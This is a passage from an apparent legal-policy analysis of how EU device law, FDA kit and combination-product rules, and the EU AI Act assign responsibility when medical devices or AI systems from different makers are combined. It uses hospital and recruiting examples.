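American law starts from the opposite position and treats a kit as a medical device in its own right. By default, the assembler must therefore file a premarket notification (510(k)) showing that the kit is substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on sale. The FDA's *Convenience Kits Interim Regulatory Guidance* (1997) waived this filing for kits that meet three conditions.

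The kit must be of a type on the FDA's list, which has more than 200 entries, from snake bite kits to hysterectomy kits. In the agency's view, these kits do not change the intended uses of their contents. Each component must be lawfully on sale and arrive in finished form, with its own packaging and label. The assembler must be able to reasonably conclude that any further processing, usually sterilisation, won't significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of any component. It must document all three conclusions and keep the records ready for inspection. It must still register, list the kit, label it truthfully and follow good manufacturing practice.

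This policy is probably the best evidence for the second view. FDA staff had been reviewing kits as whole products, and their experience led them to believe that for these kits, clearance before sale "may not be necessary to ensure protection of the public health". The agency estimated that the change could affect about 300 filings a year. But the staff also wanted to save their own time, and the guidance cites no data on patient outcomes to support their judgement.

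It also concerns kits whose contents mostly don't affect each other. A pair of scissors works the same way with a bandage next to it. The FDA was worried about the step where the assembler processes the parts. Five years later, the FDA's *Sterilized Convenience Kits for Clinical and Surgical Use* (2002) said that the agency "continues to have concerns" about finished devices that are sterilised a second time inside a kit.

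Some kits fall outside the waiver. If a kit contains a drug, the assembler has to ask the FDA's drug centre what that component requires. The policy does not cover kits that the biologics centre reviews, and the entries for several blood and urine collection kits exclude HIV testing. An assembler that has to file a 510(k) can still rely on earlier reviews of the parts by certifying that each component is lawfully on the market, using the wording in the FDA's *Kit Certification for 510(k)s* (1997).

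The biggest difference from Europe is that the FDA decides in advance, by type of kit, whether a combination has a new purpose, whereas Article 22 leaves that decision to the assembler, who has an interest in answering no. The American arrangement therefore seems safer, but it depends on a regulator having seen a lot of similar products, and no regulator has yet seen hundreds of combinations of AI systems.

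The FDA's *Unique Device Identification* (2019) lets one code on a kit replace the codes on its contents, but only if the contents are meant to stay packaged together, unaltered, until someone uses them. The FDA applies this narrow definition of a kit only to its identification rules, not to the 1997 waiver. A shop-bought first aid kit containing only devices qualifies. A tray of orthopaedic implants that a hospital sterilises and restocks after each operation does not, because one code for the tray wouldn't show which implants went into which patient. An AI product whose suppliers each release updates on their own schedule is more like the restocked tray, because a single code on the product wouldn't show which version of which model had rated a patient.

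### A monitor, a sensor and a cable

Suppose a company wants to sell small clinics a set for measuring blood oxygen. It buys a CE-marked patient monitor, finger sensor and connecting cable, each from a different maker. The monitor's instructions allow any sensor that meets a stated specification, and the cable's instructions name both of the other products. The company connects everything, gets a plausible reading and writes its Article 22 statement. Then someone checks the sensor's instructions and finds that the monitor isn't on the list of compatible models.

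The company can no longer rely on the statement, because it declared there that it had verified compatibility in accordance with all the makers' instructions. If the maker restricts the sensor to the listed monitors, the set is outside the sensor's limits of use. Under Article 22(4), the set is then a device in its own right, and the company, as its manufacturer, must have it assessed.

If the list only gives examples, and the sensor's maker also publishes a technical specification that the monitor meets, the company can probably verify compatibility against that specification and keep the lighter route. The company would be wise to get the maker's confirmation in writing.

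The case is harder when the instructions don't mention monitors. The company then has nothing to verify compatibility against, so it can't honestly sign the statement. But Article 22(4) requires a conflict with the sensor's original purpose, and nothing shows one. Neither paragraph clearly covers this case, so a cautious company would treat the combination as incompatible.

This strictness is practical, because the monitor's calibration has to match the sensor's light source. The sensor shines red and infrared light through the finger, and the monitor uses the calibration to convert the result into an oxygen level. If the calibration is wrong for the sensor, the monitor might show 95% for a patient who is really at 90%, without any error message. A plug that fits and a screen that lights up are therefore little evidence that the reading is accurate. The cheapest solution is usually to buy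 a sensor that the instructions allow, or to persuade the sensor's maker to test this monitor and add it to the list.

### An equivalent declaration for AI

The AI Act has no such route. A company that combines high-risk systems either counts as the provider of the whole and must ensure that the whole is assessed, or merely connects the systems and may not have to assess anything.

Article 22 of the MDR can already apply to AI systems that are medical devices. The company that sells the hospital's four surgical systems as a package could sign the statement if every maker's instructions allow the connections. However, Article 22(5) requires the seller to put its name on the package, and Article 25 of the AI Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if the company puts its name on that system. A name on an outer box is arguably not a name on each system inside. But software often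 has no box, and the distinction is harder to defend if all four systems open from a login screen with the seller's logo. The seller could then have the lighter duty under device law and the full duty under the AI Act for the same package.

The European Commission did not suggest a lighter route for AI in either of two recent documents. Its device bill rewrites the Article 22 statement but adds nothing about software. Its draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat some connected systems as one system but don't offer the company that connects them a smaller duty. BSA's call for a single accountable provider is closer to the first view.

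The following draft is therefore only an adaptation of Article 22 and has no official status. The assembler would list every system by provider, version and declaration of conformity, state what the combination is for, and declare that:

- Each system has passed the assessment that the AI Act requires and is used within its intended purpose and its provider's instructions.
- The combination serves no high-risk purpose that the providers' assessments left out.
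- The assembler has not changed any system's model, code or settings beyond what its provider allows.
- Wherever one system's output becomes another's input, the assembler has verified that the output has the meaning, range and accuracy that the receiving system's provider specified, for the people on whom the combination will be used.
- Users have received every provider's instructions, a description of the connections, and directions for what to do when one system fails.
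- The assembler has tested the connected systems by the methods described in an annex, and the declaration covers only the listed versions.

The restriction to listed versions is stricter than anything in Article 22. Without it, the assembler would be vouching for products that its suppliers could later change.

The recruiting tool and most other products built on general-purpose models would fail the first of these points. The declaration would mainly help companies that combine finished high-risk systems, a much smaller group than the companies asking for relief.

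### What "compatible" could mean for AI parts

The more serious objection is that nobody could check what the assembler declares. Under the MDR, devices are compatible if, when used together as intended, they keep performing as intended, fit together without modification, and/or do not interfere with each other. The "and/or" makes this definition loose even for hardware. For two AI systems, fitting together without modification means very little. System C, the hospital's ward monitor, will accept any number in the right format as a risk rating, even a wrong one.

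Supporters of the second view can reply that this is a gap in the paperwork, which could be filled by an interface specification describing what one product may send and what another can accept. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, already lets a sender label a number as the probability of a particular outcome. The maker of System C could go further and require a probability of death within 30 days, accurate to within two percentage points, for adults having planned surgery. An assembler could then compare System A's risk scores with the outcomes of several thousand patients and declare the two systems compatible or not. If System A's vendor recalibrated the model, the assembler could repeat the test.

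This reply works for much of the problem, including the recalibration that shifts the meaning of "high-risk", but not for errors that coincide. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients deteriorate after surgery, and System A wrongly rated 100 of them low-risk. System C misses 5% of deteriorations with its tight alarm thresholds and 20% with its loose ones. It would miss 45 of the 900 patients whom System A rated correctly and 20 of the other 100, or 65 in all.

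But the patients whom System A misjudges may also be harder for System C to read, for example because a drug keeps their heart rate steady. If System C misses half of those 100, the total rises to 95. System A's error rate is the same in both cases, and System C's 20% can still be correct for low-rated patients in general. Both cases would therefore satisfy an interface specification containing all these figures, and only testing the two systems together on the same patients would reveal the difference.

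So the lighter declaration is reasonable where the parts don't affect each other's performance, as in a pouch of surgical tools, or where the makers have already tested the particular connection. For the hospital chain, "appropriate" validation would have to include testing the four systems together, so the assembler would do much of the work required under the first view. Even for the simpler checks, the assembler needs a specification from the maker of System C, because only the maker knows which inputs the system was built to handle. Article 22 gives the assembler no power to demand that specification.

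## Third view: the makers of the parts share the duty

On this view, the maker of a part still has legal duties towards the finished product after someone else buys the part and builds it in.

The argument is that the maker knows things about the part that the integrator may not, such as how it was built, which tests it failed during development and what other customers have complained about. Suppose the language model behind a recruiting tool tends to misread the CVs of people who changed careers after a long illness. The integrator that sells the tool may have only three such CVs in its test set and miss the problem, while the model's developer has already heard about it from two other customers. The developer is also best placed to correct the model. If the law makes the integrator solely responsible, the developer has no legal reason to disclose the problem and may have a commercial reason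 not to.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, derives a similar division of duties from four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The developer of a large model chooses the training data and can foresee some faults that will appear in many products, so it should answer for the model's transparency and safety. The company that adapts or uses the model decides what it is for and whether a person checks the output, so that company should manage the risks of that use.

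The makers of the parts could share the duty in two ways. They might only have to help an assembler who is responsible for the whole system, and the AI Act contains a version of this. Or they might be responsible for the whole system together, with no assembler above them. American law comes closer to this stricter version for a small group of medical products.

### A drug and a laser from different companies

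Most American combination products have one applicant, such as the maker of the injection pen. But suppose one company makes a drug that is activated by light of a certain wavelength, and another makes the laser. Each sells its product under its own approval, for use with the other, and nobody holds an approval for the pair. The FDA calls the pair a cross-labelled combination product and each company a "constituent part applicant".

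Now a patient comes out of treatment with a severe skin burn, and the clinic tells the drug company. The drug may have made the skin too sensitive, the laser may have delivered too much energy, or the clinic may have waited too long between the drug and the laser. The drug company can examine its drug but not the laser, and the laser company doesn't know about the burn.

Until 2016 the FDA had no safety reporting rules written specifically for combination products. It applied the separate rules for drugs, devices and biological products, which have different triggers and deadlines, and it wasn't always clear which ones a company had to follow. The FDA said in the Federal Register (2016) that this could lead to inconsistent and incomplete reports. The agency held a hearing on combination products in 2002 and proposed a rule in 2009. The final rule, Subpart B of 21 CFR Part 4, took effect in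 January 2017.

Section 4.103 of the rule covers cases like the burn. A company that learns of a death, a serious injury or another adverse experience associated with the combination must tell the other company within five calendar days of receiving the information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Combination Products* (2017), it must also keep a copy of what it sent, the dates it received and sent the information, and the recipient's name and address. Each company then decides whether the rules for its own type of product require a report to the FDA.

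According to FDA's guidance on the rule, *Postmarketing Safety Reporting for Combination Products* (2019), the company can forward the original information without analysing it. But it must forward the information even if the event was expected, and even if it believes that only its own part was involved.

Some companies and trade groups had asked for that exception, wanting to share a report only if the event concerned the other company's product. Some also thought five days was too short to evaluate an event. The FDA refused because it wanted each company to judge the event using its own knowledge of its own part. This is the main argument for the third view, applied to incident reports. Others worried about trade secrets. The rule doesn't require companies to share any, and the FDA replied in the Federal Register that reports from clinics and patients were unlikely to contain them.

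The duty under section 4.103 is narrow. If the laser malfunctions without hurting anyone, its maker does not have to tell the drug company, even though the malfunction might be the best warning of a future burn. Neither company has to share what it learns later about the same event, though the FDA recommends it. The section also does not settle which company must redesign its product.

It also leaves out most suppliers. In one of the FDA's examples, SyringeCo sells general-use syringes under its own clearance, and PharmaCo packs them with vials of a drug under a single approval. SyringeCo must report problems with its syringes under the ordinary device rules, but it has no duty to PharmaCo under section 4.103 because it never applied to market the syringe as part of the combined product. PharmaCo should secure SyringeCo's help through its purchasing arrangements.

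The laser and drug companies share a duty because each holds an approval for use with the other's product. A developer that offers a language model to any paying customer is much more like SyringeCo. The American rule therefore supports the third view for parts that their makers intended to be used together, but gives it little support for general-purpose parts.

### Who wanted duties for model developers

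The AI Act could have treated every model developer like SyringeCo. Teichmann notes that earlier drafts focused on end uses. That approach would have left most of the work to the companies that build products on the models.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) cites Alex Engler and Andrea Renda's 2022 work for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, for the conclusion that providers of high-risk systems in complex supply chains can't fully comply by themselves. It cites a white paper by Allison and colleagues for the same point. That white paper also called for standards for passing information along the chain.

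The European Parliament's June 2023 position went much further. Before releasing a foundation model (roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose model), a developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the model's data sources, and involve independent experts in testing. The developer would also have had to run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database, and write instructions that companies building on the model could use. Parliament also wanted to make unfair contract terms unenforceable if a supplier had imposed them on a small company.

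Civil society groups and small businesses also wanted developers of general-purpose AI to share responsibility, though for different reasons. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and a group of researchers argued that the law should cover general-purpose AI throughout its development, not only in finished applications, and that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted large model developers to do a fair share of the compliance work because it would otherwise fall on the smaller firms that build on their models.

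They got some of this in the final Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and most other model developers must at least document their models. But no developer has to show that its model is fit for a high-risk product, and the disclaimer remains.

### What suppliers owe under Article 25

When a company such as the retailer with the promotion tool takes over the role of provider, Article 25(2) of the AI Act requires the original vendor to help it. In June 2026 Schnurr complained that the scope of this help remained undetermined. The July amendments answered part of the complaint. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the vendor's duty includes three things, where relevant:

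- handing over technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties
- informing the retailer about known limitations and failure modes
- giving the retailer targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The duty to disclose known failure modes is probably the most valuable, because the retailer wouldn't know which failures to ask about. If the vendor had heard that its tool misreads the CVs of career-changers, it would have to tell the retailer.

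A vendor that has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one is exempt from the duty to help. (Read literally, the exemption cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the vendor's role as provider, but the rest of the wording suggests that the lawmakers meant only the duty to help.) The exemption makes little sense for a system that is already high-risk. So the vendor of an assessed CV-ranking tool has to help, while the provider of a chat assistant that nobody has assessed can opt out in its terms, even though an integrator is likely to need more help with the assistant.

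The original vendor may not know that it owes anyone help. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider. A vendor with thousands of customers connecting over the internet can't easily tell which of them have modified its system.

Article 25(4) covers companies that supply a part for someone else's high-risk system. The part can be an AI system, tool, service, component or process, and the amended text also names AI models. The supplier and the provider must have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

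The agreement has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which leaves much to negotiate. Schnurr sets out what an integrator might need for several of the Act's requirements. For risk management, the supplier could state the part's intended purpose, the risks it has identified and what it has done about them. For accuracy, it could describe how performance varies between inputs and over time, and what tends to reduce it. For record-keeping, it could give access to its logs, which a company that calls a model over the internet typically can't see. These proposals are sensible, but a small company would have to obtain each item from a supplier that may be a thousand times its size.

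Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement. For example, the volunteers who maintain a free program for extracting text from PDFs owe the recruiting company nothing. But the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. If the recruiting company downloads one with open weights, Article 25(4) seems to require a written agreement with a developer who may never learn that the company exists. The licence might count as the agreement, but open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties and contain no promise of assistance.

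Article 25 doesn't apply until the other high-risk rules do, so nobody yet knows what these agreements will look like.

### What model providers owe under Article 53

The duties of model providers started earlier, on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to EOC's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a repost of a Commission notice from July 2025. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

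Under Article 53(1)(b), a model provider must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and the licence. The provider must also describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means for integrating the model. Where applicable, it must state the type and origin of the training data and how it selected and cleaned the data.

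Teichmann compares this documentation to a model card, a standard summary that also reports known failures and test results for different groups of people. The comparison seems generous to Annex XII, which lists neither. A provider could fill in every item and still tell the recruiting company nothing about career-changers. The company would have to rely on the general duty to explain the model's limitations, and would have to know or suspect that something was missing.

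Providers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to answer requests for further information that a downstream company needs, normally within 14 days. But signing is voluntary, and providers may still withhold trade secrets.

If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and information on how to use it, the provider doesn't have to prepare the Annex XII documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. An exempt provider may still need an agreement under the article on suppliers.

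A company that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, can become a model provider itself. According to Schnurr, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a change meets this test if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

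Hardly any integrator will reach that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, in the data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the recruiting company fine-tunes the model once on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 50,000th of the threshold. The company would also be far below the thresholds it may use if it can't find out or estimate the original figure, which are a third of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

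This is convenient for integrators and leaves the original developer as the model provider. But a small amount of fine-tuning can noticeably change how a model treats certain applicants, and the developer's documentation won't describe the changed version. Teichmann suggests looking instead at how far the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the new use is high-risk. That would fit the purpose of the rules better, although a company can count operations much more easily than it can measure a change in behaviour. Even above the threshold, a modifier should mainly document its own changes and can otherwise rely on the original developer's documentation.

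### How far the information travels

Suppose the recruiting company licenses its assistant from one firm, which runs it on another firm's model. Schnurr gives Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models, as an example. The recruiting company has a contract with the assistant's provider but not with the model's developer.

On its face, Article 25(4) requires the recruiting company to have an agreement with each maker of a part. But the company may not know everyone whose work went into its assistant, and the model's developer may not know that the model is ranking job applicants. Cloud platforms create the same problem, because a customer can rent a model without dealing with its developer.

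Schnurr would therefore pass the information along the chain of existing contracts. The recruiting company would ask the assistant's provider, which would ask the model's developer and pass on the answer. This seems more practical than expecting every integrator to trace all its indirect suppliers. The Act's recitals give this approach some support, since they refer to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system. But Article 25(4) largely leaves open what the developer owes the assistant's provider, which isn't the provider of a high-risk system. Article 53 entitles that provider to the general documentation, but not necessarily to what the recruiting company has asked for. One reluctant company in the middle of the chain could also delay the information for everyone after it.

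Services that a system calls while running are harder still. An AI agent might use a search engine to look up an applicant's former employer and let the results affect the ranking. Nobody can negotiate a written agreement in the second or two that the connection lasts, and the search company usually won't know what the query was for. The open-source exemption doesn't help, because a service that is free to use isn't normally available under an open-source licence.

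Schnurr's answer is that Article 25(4) should apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. Suppliers should also be able to rule out high-risk use, though not if they have marketed their product for it or have knowingly accepted it. For the search engine this is surely right. For the model it is less convincing, because the developer would owe the recruiting company more or less depending on whether another firm stands between them, even though the model affects the ranking just as much either way. (Microsoft is among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though Schnurr wrote in a personal capacity.)

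It is also unclear whether a supplier can opt out of Article 25(4). Suppose the assistant's provider has clearly forbidden high-risk use, and the recruiting company builds the assistant into its tool anyway. Under Article 25(2), the assistant's provider owes no help. But the assistant is also a component of a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) contains no such exemption. Schnurr wants the Commission to clarify how the two paragraphs fit together. The lawmakers amended both in July 2026 and still put the exemption in only one, which suggests that Article 25(4) has no opt-out. In practice this may not help the recruiting company much, since a supplier can end a contract that the customer has broken.

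Trade secrets limit what even a willing supplier will share. Article 25(5) protects them in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4. This is probably a drafting slip, since paragraph 3 has nothing to do with sharing information, and the recitals say that suppliers' cooperation shouldn't compromise their trade secrets. Schnurr proposes three channels:

- The supplier publishes general information, such as what the part does.
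- It gives test results and other sensitive information to the integrator in confidence.
- It shows the most sensitive material, such as details of data sourcing or security weaknesses, only to an authority or a trusted third party.

The last channel resembles the FDA's master files, but Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for it. The parties could agree by contract to use a private examiner. But if the supplier wanted to send the information to an authority instead of the integrator, the Commission would first have to clarify whether that satisfies the duty.

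There is little evidence yet on what integrators receive. Schnurr reports that they are already asking their suppliers for clarity, but doesn't measure the answers. The best-known figures concern what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores developers by how many of 100 indicators they satisfy. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

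The 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, so its lower average doesn't show that the same developers had become more secretive. It also came out before the Commission could enforce Article 53. The index counts only public information, but a developer can satisfy that article by giving its documentation to customers privately. Still, some of the largest gaps are in the information an integrator most needs from the developer, because it can't reconstruct the training data by testing the model.

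### Would the high-risk rules spread to every input?

Suppliers have a reasonable objection to this. A company that sells web search, cloud storage or address data may have 50,000 customers, of whom perhaps 20 are building high-risk systems. If each of those 20 can demand test reports, logs and a named contact, the supplier must either maintain a compliance department for a tiny part of its business or refuse to serve them. A law meant to regulate only high-risk systems would in effect regulate every input to them. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw if they find the duties uncertain or excessive, and that the loss would be greatest in fields like medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

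The objection is strongest against an unlimited duty, but Article 25(4) covers only assistance that the integrator needs to fulfil its obligations under the Act. A supplier may therefore decline a request unrelated to those obligations. Schnurr suggests a further limit, under which the integrator should be able to ask more about inputs that have a greater effect on the finished system's risks.

An integrator could estimate this effect fairly easily by replacing one input at a time. Suppose the recruiting company runs 1,000 past vacancies through its tool and finds that using a different address database changes three shortlists, while using a different model changes 400. It would then have good grounds to question the model's developer closely and leave the database company alone. The test is crude, since the three changed shortlists might all involve the same ethnic group, but it is a much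 better guide to risk than whether the integrator has a direct contract with the supplier.

The third view has another weakness that full disclosure by suppliers would not fix. In the hospital chain, the vendors of Systems A and C could disclose all their error rates and still not know whether the two systems fail on the same patients. They could find out by running both systems on the same records, but Article 25 does not clearly require them to.

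The Act's version of the third view fits this chain badly, because a supplier owes its duties to the provider of a high-risk system, and the chain as a whole has no obvious provider. System C's vendor could argue that System A is "used" in its product, since the monitor reads System A's scores. But the hospital chose System A, and the two vendors may have no contract with each other, in which case they would owe each other nothing on Schnurr's reading of Article 25(4).

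The American rule for the laser and the drug might suit the hospital better. If the vendors of Systems A and C had each obtained an assessment for use with the other's product, the law could reasonably require them to test the pair and to forward reports of harm within five days. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Schnurr finds no equivalent duty for other companies in the supply chain to cooperate in the investigation. Even the American rule would work only for vendors that knew about each other, and if the hospital connected the systems itself, it may be the only party that knows they are connected.

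## Fourth view: whoever connects the parts in use answers for the result

Nobody sells the chain of four AI systems in the hospital example, so there is no seller to assess it or sign a declaration about it. Under the fourth view, the hospital is responsible for the result because it connected the systems.

Many other combinations exist only in use. Some surgeons join hip implant parts from different makers. An AI agent may pick a search engine and a database while it works on a task, and that combination may last only a few seconds. Schnurr gives the example of a financial adviser agent that relies on four specialised agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation. Their interaction can produce new behaviour, so somebody has to study them together. The maker of one agent can't do that for every customer.

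The party that connects the parts also knows the setting best. A vendor can't know that a particular ward has one nurse at night, or that most of a hospital's surgical patients are over 75. The hospital knows both, and it can disconnect System A from System C within minutes if the ratings turn out to be wrong.

### When a hospital makes its own device

Device law already makes hospitals responsible for some devices. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a hospital or other health institution in the EU can make a device for its own use without a CE mark or a notified body. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), which is not legally binding, making a device can include combining it with another one, "where the combination creates a new device". The hospital then has to meet these conditions:

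- The device meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, or the hospital publicly explains which ones it does not fully meet.
- The hospital makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system and does not transfer it to another legal entity.
- The hospital can justify why no equivalent device on the market meets the needs of these patients at the appropriate level of performance.
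- It documents the device's design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose, publishes a declaration, and answers the authority's questions.
- It reviews its clinical experience with the device and corrects any faults.
- It does not make the device on an industrial scale.

These conditions would be fairly demanding for the hospital. The authority could ask for data on whether the parts are compatible. The hospital couldn't justify its chain of parts by the low cost, because the guidance excludes devices that an institution makes purely for financial reasons. If a vendor later sold a CE-marked package that served the same patients at least as well, the hospital should start moving to it. The hospital also couldn't give its connecting software to a hospital in another legal entity, though it could share a written protocol describing how it made the connections.

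However, EU law doesn't require anyone outside the hospital to check the device before its first use.

It is also unclear when a combination creates a new device. Suppose System A produced only a percentage and System C accepted only "high" or "low". Someone at the hospital would have to write a rule to convert one into the other, perhaps with a cut-off at 5%. A patient with a 4% risk of death would then get the looser alarm thresholds because of a number the hospital chose. This rule puts a clinical decision into software, and the guidance gives software that a hospital develops for its own staff to use on site as an example of an in-house device. If the hospital only passes on a rating that both makers' instructions describe, it is much harder to say that the hospital has made anything new.

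The hospital can also come under Article 5(5) by changing a device's intended purpose. If System C's instructions allow only risk grades that doctors enter by hand, a hospital that feeds it automated scores has arguably made such a change. The guidance applies Article 5(5) when the institution changes the purpose, but leaves it to national law when an individual professional uses a device outside its intended purpose. A doctor who types System A's score into System C once is therefore treated differently from a hospital that permanently connects the two.

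The pending revision of device law would loosen the conditions for in-house devices. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, hospitals could transfer these devices to other institutions if this served public health, and they would have to give the authorities less information. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that the bill would also drop the requirement that no equivalent device exists on the market. A hospital could then build its own chain even if it could buy a certified one, and pass it on to others. After a few such transfers, the chain would closely resemble a commercial product that no outsider had assessed.

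### Risk management under IEC 80001-1

IEC 80001-1 is an international standard for organisations that connect medical devices to an IT network. It applies even if the connection doesn't create a new device. The organisation must decide who is responsible for the risks, get the necessary information from suppliers, and consider what could go wrong before it connects anything. It must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the process when the network changes.

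For the hospital chain, this would mean asking what System C does if System A is offline and sends no rating, or if a rating reaches the wrong patient's record. The standard describes a process but doesn't set a pass mark, such as the maximum share of deteriorations the chain may miss.

The standard is voluntary unless national law or a contract makes it binding. The MDR doesn't require hospitals to follow it, and they don't have to report to the EU whether they do, so the standard's existence is weak evidence that they carry out this work.

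### What deployers owe under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's main duties for deployers. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties don't apply yet. They would apply to the hospital chain roughly as follows.

| Duty | What the hospital must do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use each system according to its provider's instructions | All four sets of instructions may allow the connections although nobody has tested the chain |
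| Oversight | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A nurse who oversees System C may not know that System A's rating has loosened the alarms |
| Input data | Ensure that data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose | Two systems may fail on the same patients |
| Monitoring | Monitor each system's operation, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend a system that may present a risk | A fault may show only in the combined results |
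| Logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Nobody has to compare one system's logs with another's |

The duty on input data is the most useful of these. System A's ratings are input data for System C, and the hospital controls whether System C receives them. The hospital should therefore have to check that the ratings suit System C's purpose, and probably check again after System A's vendor recalibrates the model. But this duty covers only one connection at a time. Every duty in Article 26 refers to a single high-risk system, and none requires the deployer to assess the combined systems as a whole.

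Article 27 comes closer, since it requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. But it covers only the uses in Annex III, which don't include the hospital's devices, and it exempts most private employers. The European Union's July amendments simplified the paperwork under Article 27 and left Article 26 unchanged, though the Commission's future guidelines must now cover Article 26 too.

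The hospital's duties under Article 26 may never take effect, because the article will not apply to medical devices if they move to Section B of Annex I. Device law wouldn't fill the gap because it generally doesn't regulate how healthcare professionals use a device, as the Medical Device Coordination Group notes. National law would then have to define what a hospital owes its patients when it connects certified devices.

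### Has the hospital become a provider?

A party can be a provider under the AI Act without selling anything because, as Schnurr explains, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If the chain is an AI system, the hospital has developed it, or had it developed, and put it into service. The chain's combined outputs affect how closely staff watch a patient and when the patient goes home. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat systems linked in this way as one system if they influenced a hiring decision, so it seems odd to assess them only separately when they influence the care of surgical patients.

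Against this view, a provider acts under its own name or trademark, and the hospital's chain doesn't have a name. The hospital hasn't rebranded any of the four systems or changed their code. In Schnurr's example, System C is already designed to use System A's risk class, so its maker seems to have planned the connection. If connecting two products made a hospital a provider, any hospital that linked two AI devices would need a provider's technical file and quality management system, and many might leave their devices unconnected. Some patients would be worse off, since a ward monitor that uses a patient's surgical risk is probably better than one that doesn't.

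Schnurr finds it unclear which system in such a chain has been modified, and how to divide responsibility between the makers of the parts and the operator that connects them. He wants the AI Office to address both points in its guidance.

On the more convincing reading, the hospital remains a deployer as long as it makes only connections that the instructions describe. It probably becomes more than a deployer if it writes its own conversion rule or uses a system for a purpose that the instructions exclude. The hospital can usually tell from the paperwork which case applies. The drawback is that if the instructions allow every connection in a chain, the chain may never be assessed as a whole.

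Calling the hospital a provider might not achieve much anyway. An AI device is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if the law requires a third-party conformity assessment for it, or for the product it belongs to. An in-house device under Article 5(5) of the MDR doesn't need one. On a literal reading, the chain could therefore be a new device with the hospital as its manufacturer and still not be a high-risk AI system. The hospital would remain the deployer of the four high-risk systems in the chain, but the AI Act would not require an assessment of the whole. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted this result, and a court might avoid it.

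### Uses that nobody planned

The fourth view must also cover employers whose staff find new uses for a general assistant. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, among the steps that make an organisation a provider. An HR officer could do this in ten minutes by saving a prompt as a reusable agent and giving it access to a folder of CVs. If the officer instead types the same request by hand every Monday, it is much less clear whether the employer is a provider, although the applicants are compared in the same way.

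If the assistant isn't high-risk and the employer hasn't become a provider, Article 26 doesn't apply either, because it covers only deployers of high-risk systems. The employer would then have no duty under the Act to check whether the comparisons are any good. The fourth view would close this gap, since the employer gave its HR staff the assistant and can tell them not to use it to compare candidates.

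Schnurr is wary of taking this view too far. He describes a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers by hand. If this made the university a provider, a great many other deployers would become providers too, which he thinks could conflict with the Act's proportionate approach. The two cases differ in risk. A teacher who marks 40 scripts against a wrong solution will probably notice the error, but an HR officer who reads only a generated table of 40 candidates won't notice what is missing from it. A duty on deployers could reasonably apply to the HR table without applying to the exam questions.

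Schnurr's agent that drifts into hiring work is a harder case, because no one decided that it should do that work. But someone did decide to connect the agent to the company's information systems, and the fourth view can be applied to that decision. The company could have asked whether the agent needed access to applicants' files without foreseeing the hiring work.

Limiting an agent's access to tools also makes testing more practical. An agent that makes three calls, choosing freely among 20 tools each time, has 8,000 possible sequences of tools. With four tools it has 64, and a company could test them all, though not with every possible input.

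The company's responsibility has limits, however. In Schnurr's example, the assistant's provider adds planning and tool use, so a company that connected a chat assistant to its files in January may have an agent in June without making any new connection. It would be unfair to hold only the company responsible for that change, and Schnurr leaves open how to divide responsibility between the company and the provider.

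### Can deployers assess anything?

One objection is that hospitals and employers rarely have staff who could evaluate a model, and they can't see inside the products they buy. The July amendments also softened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

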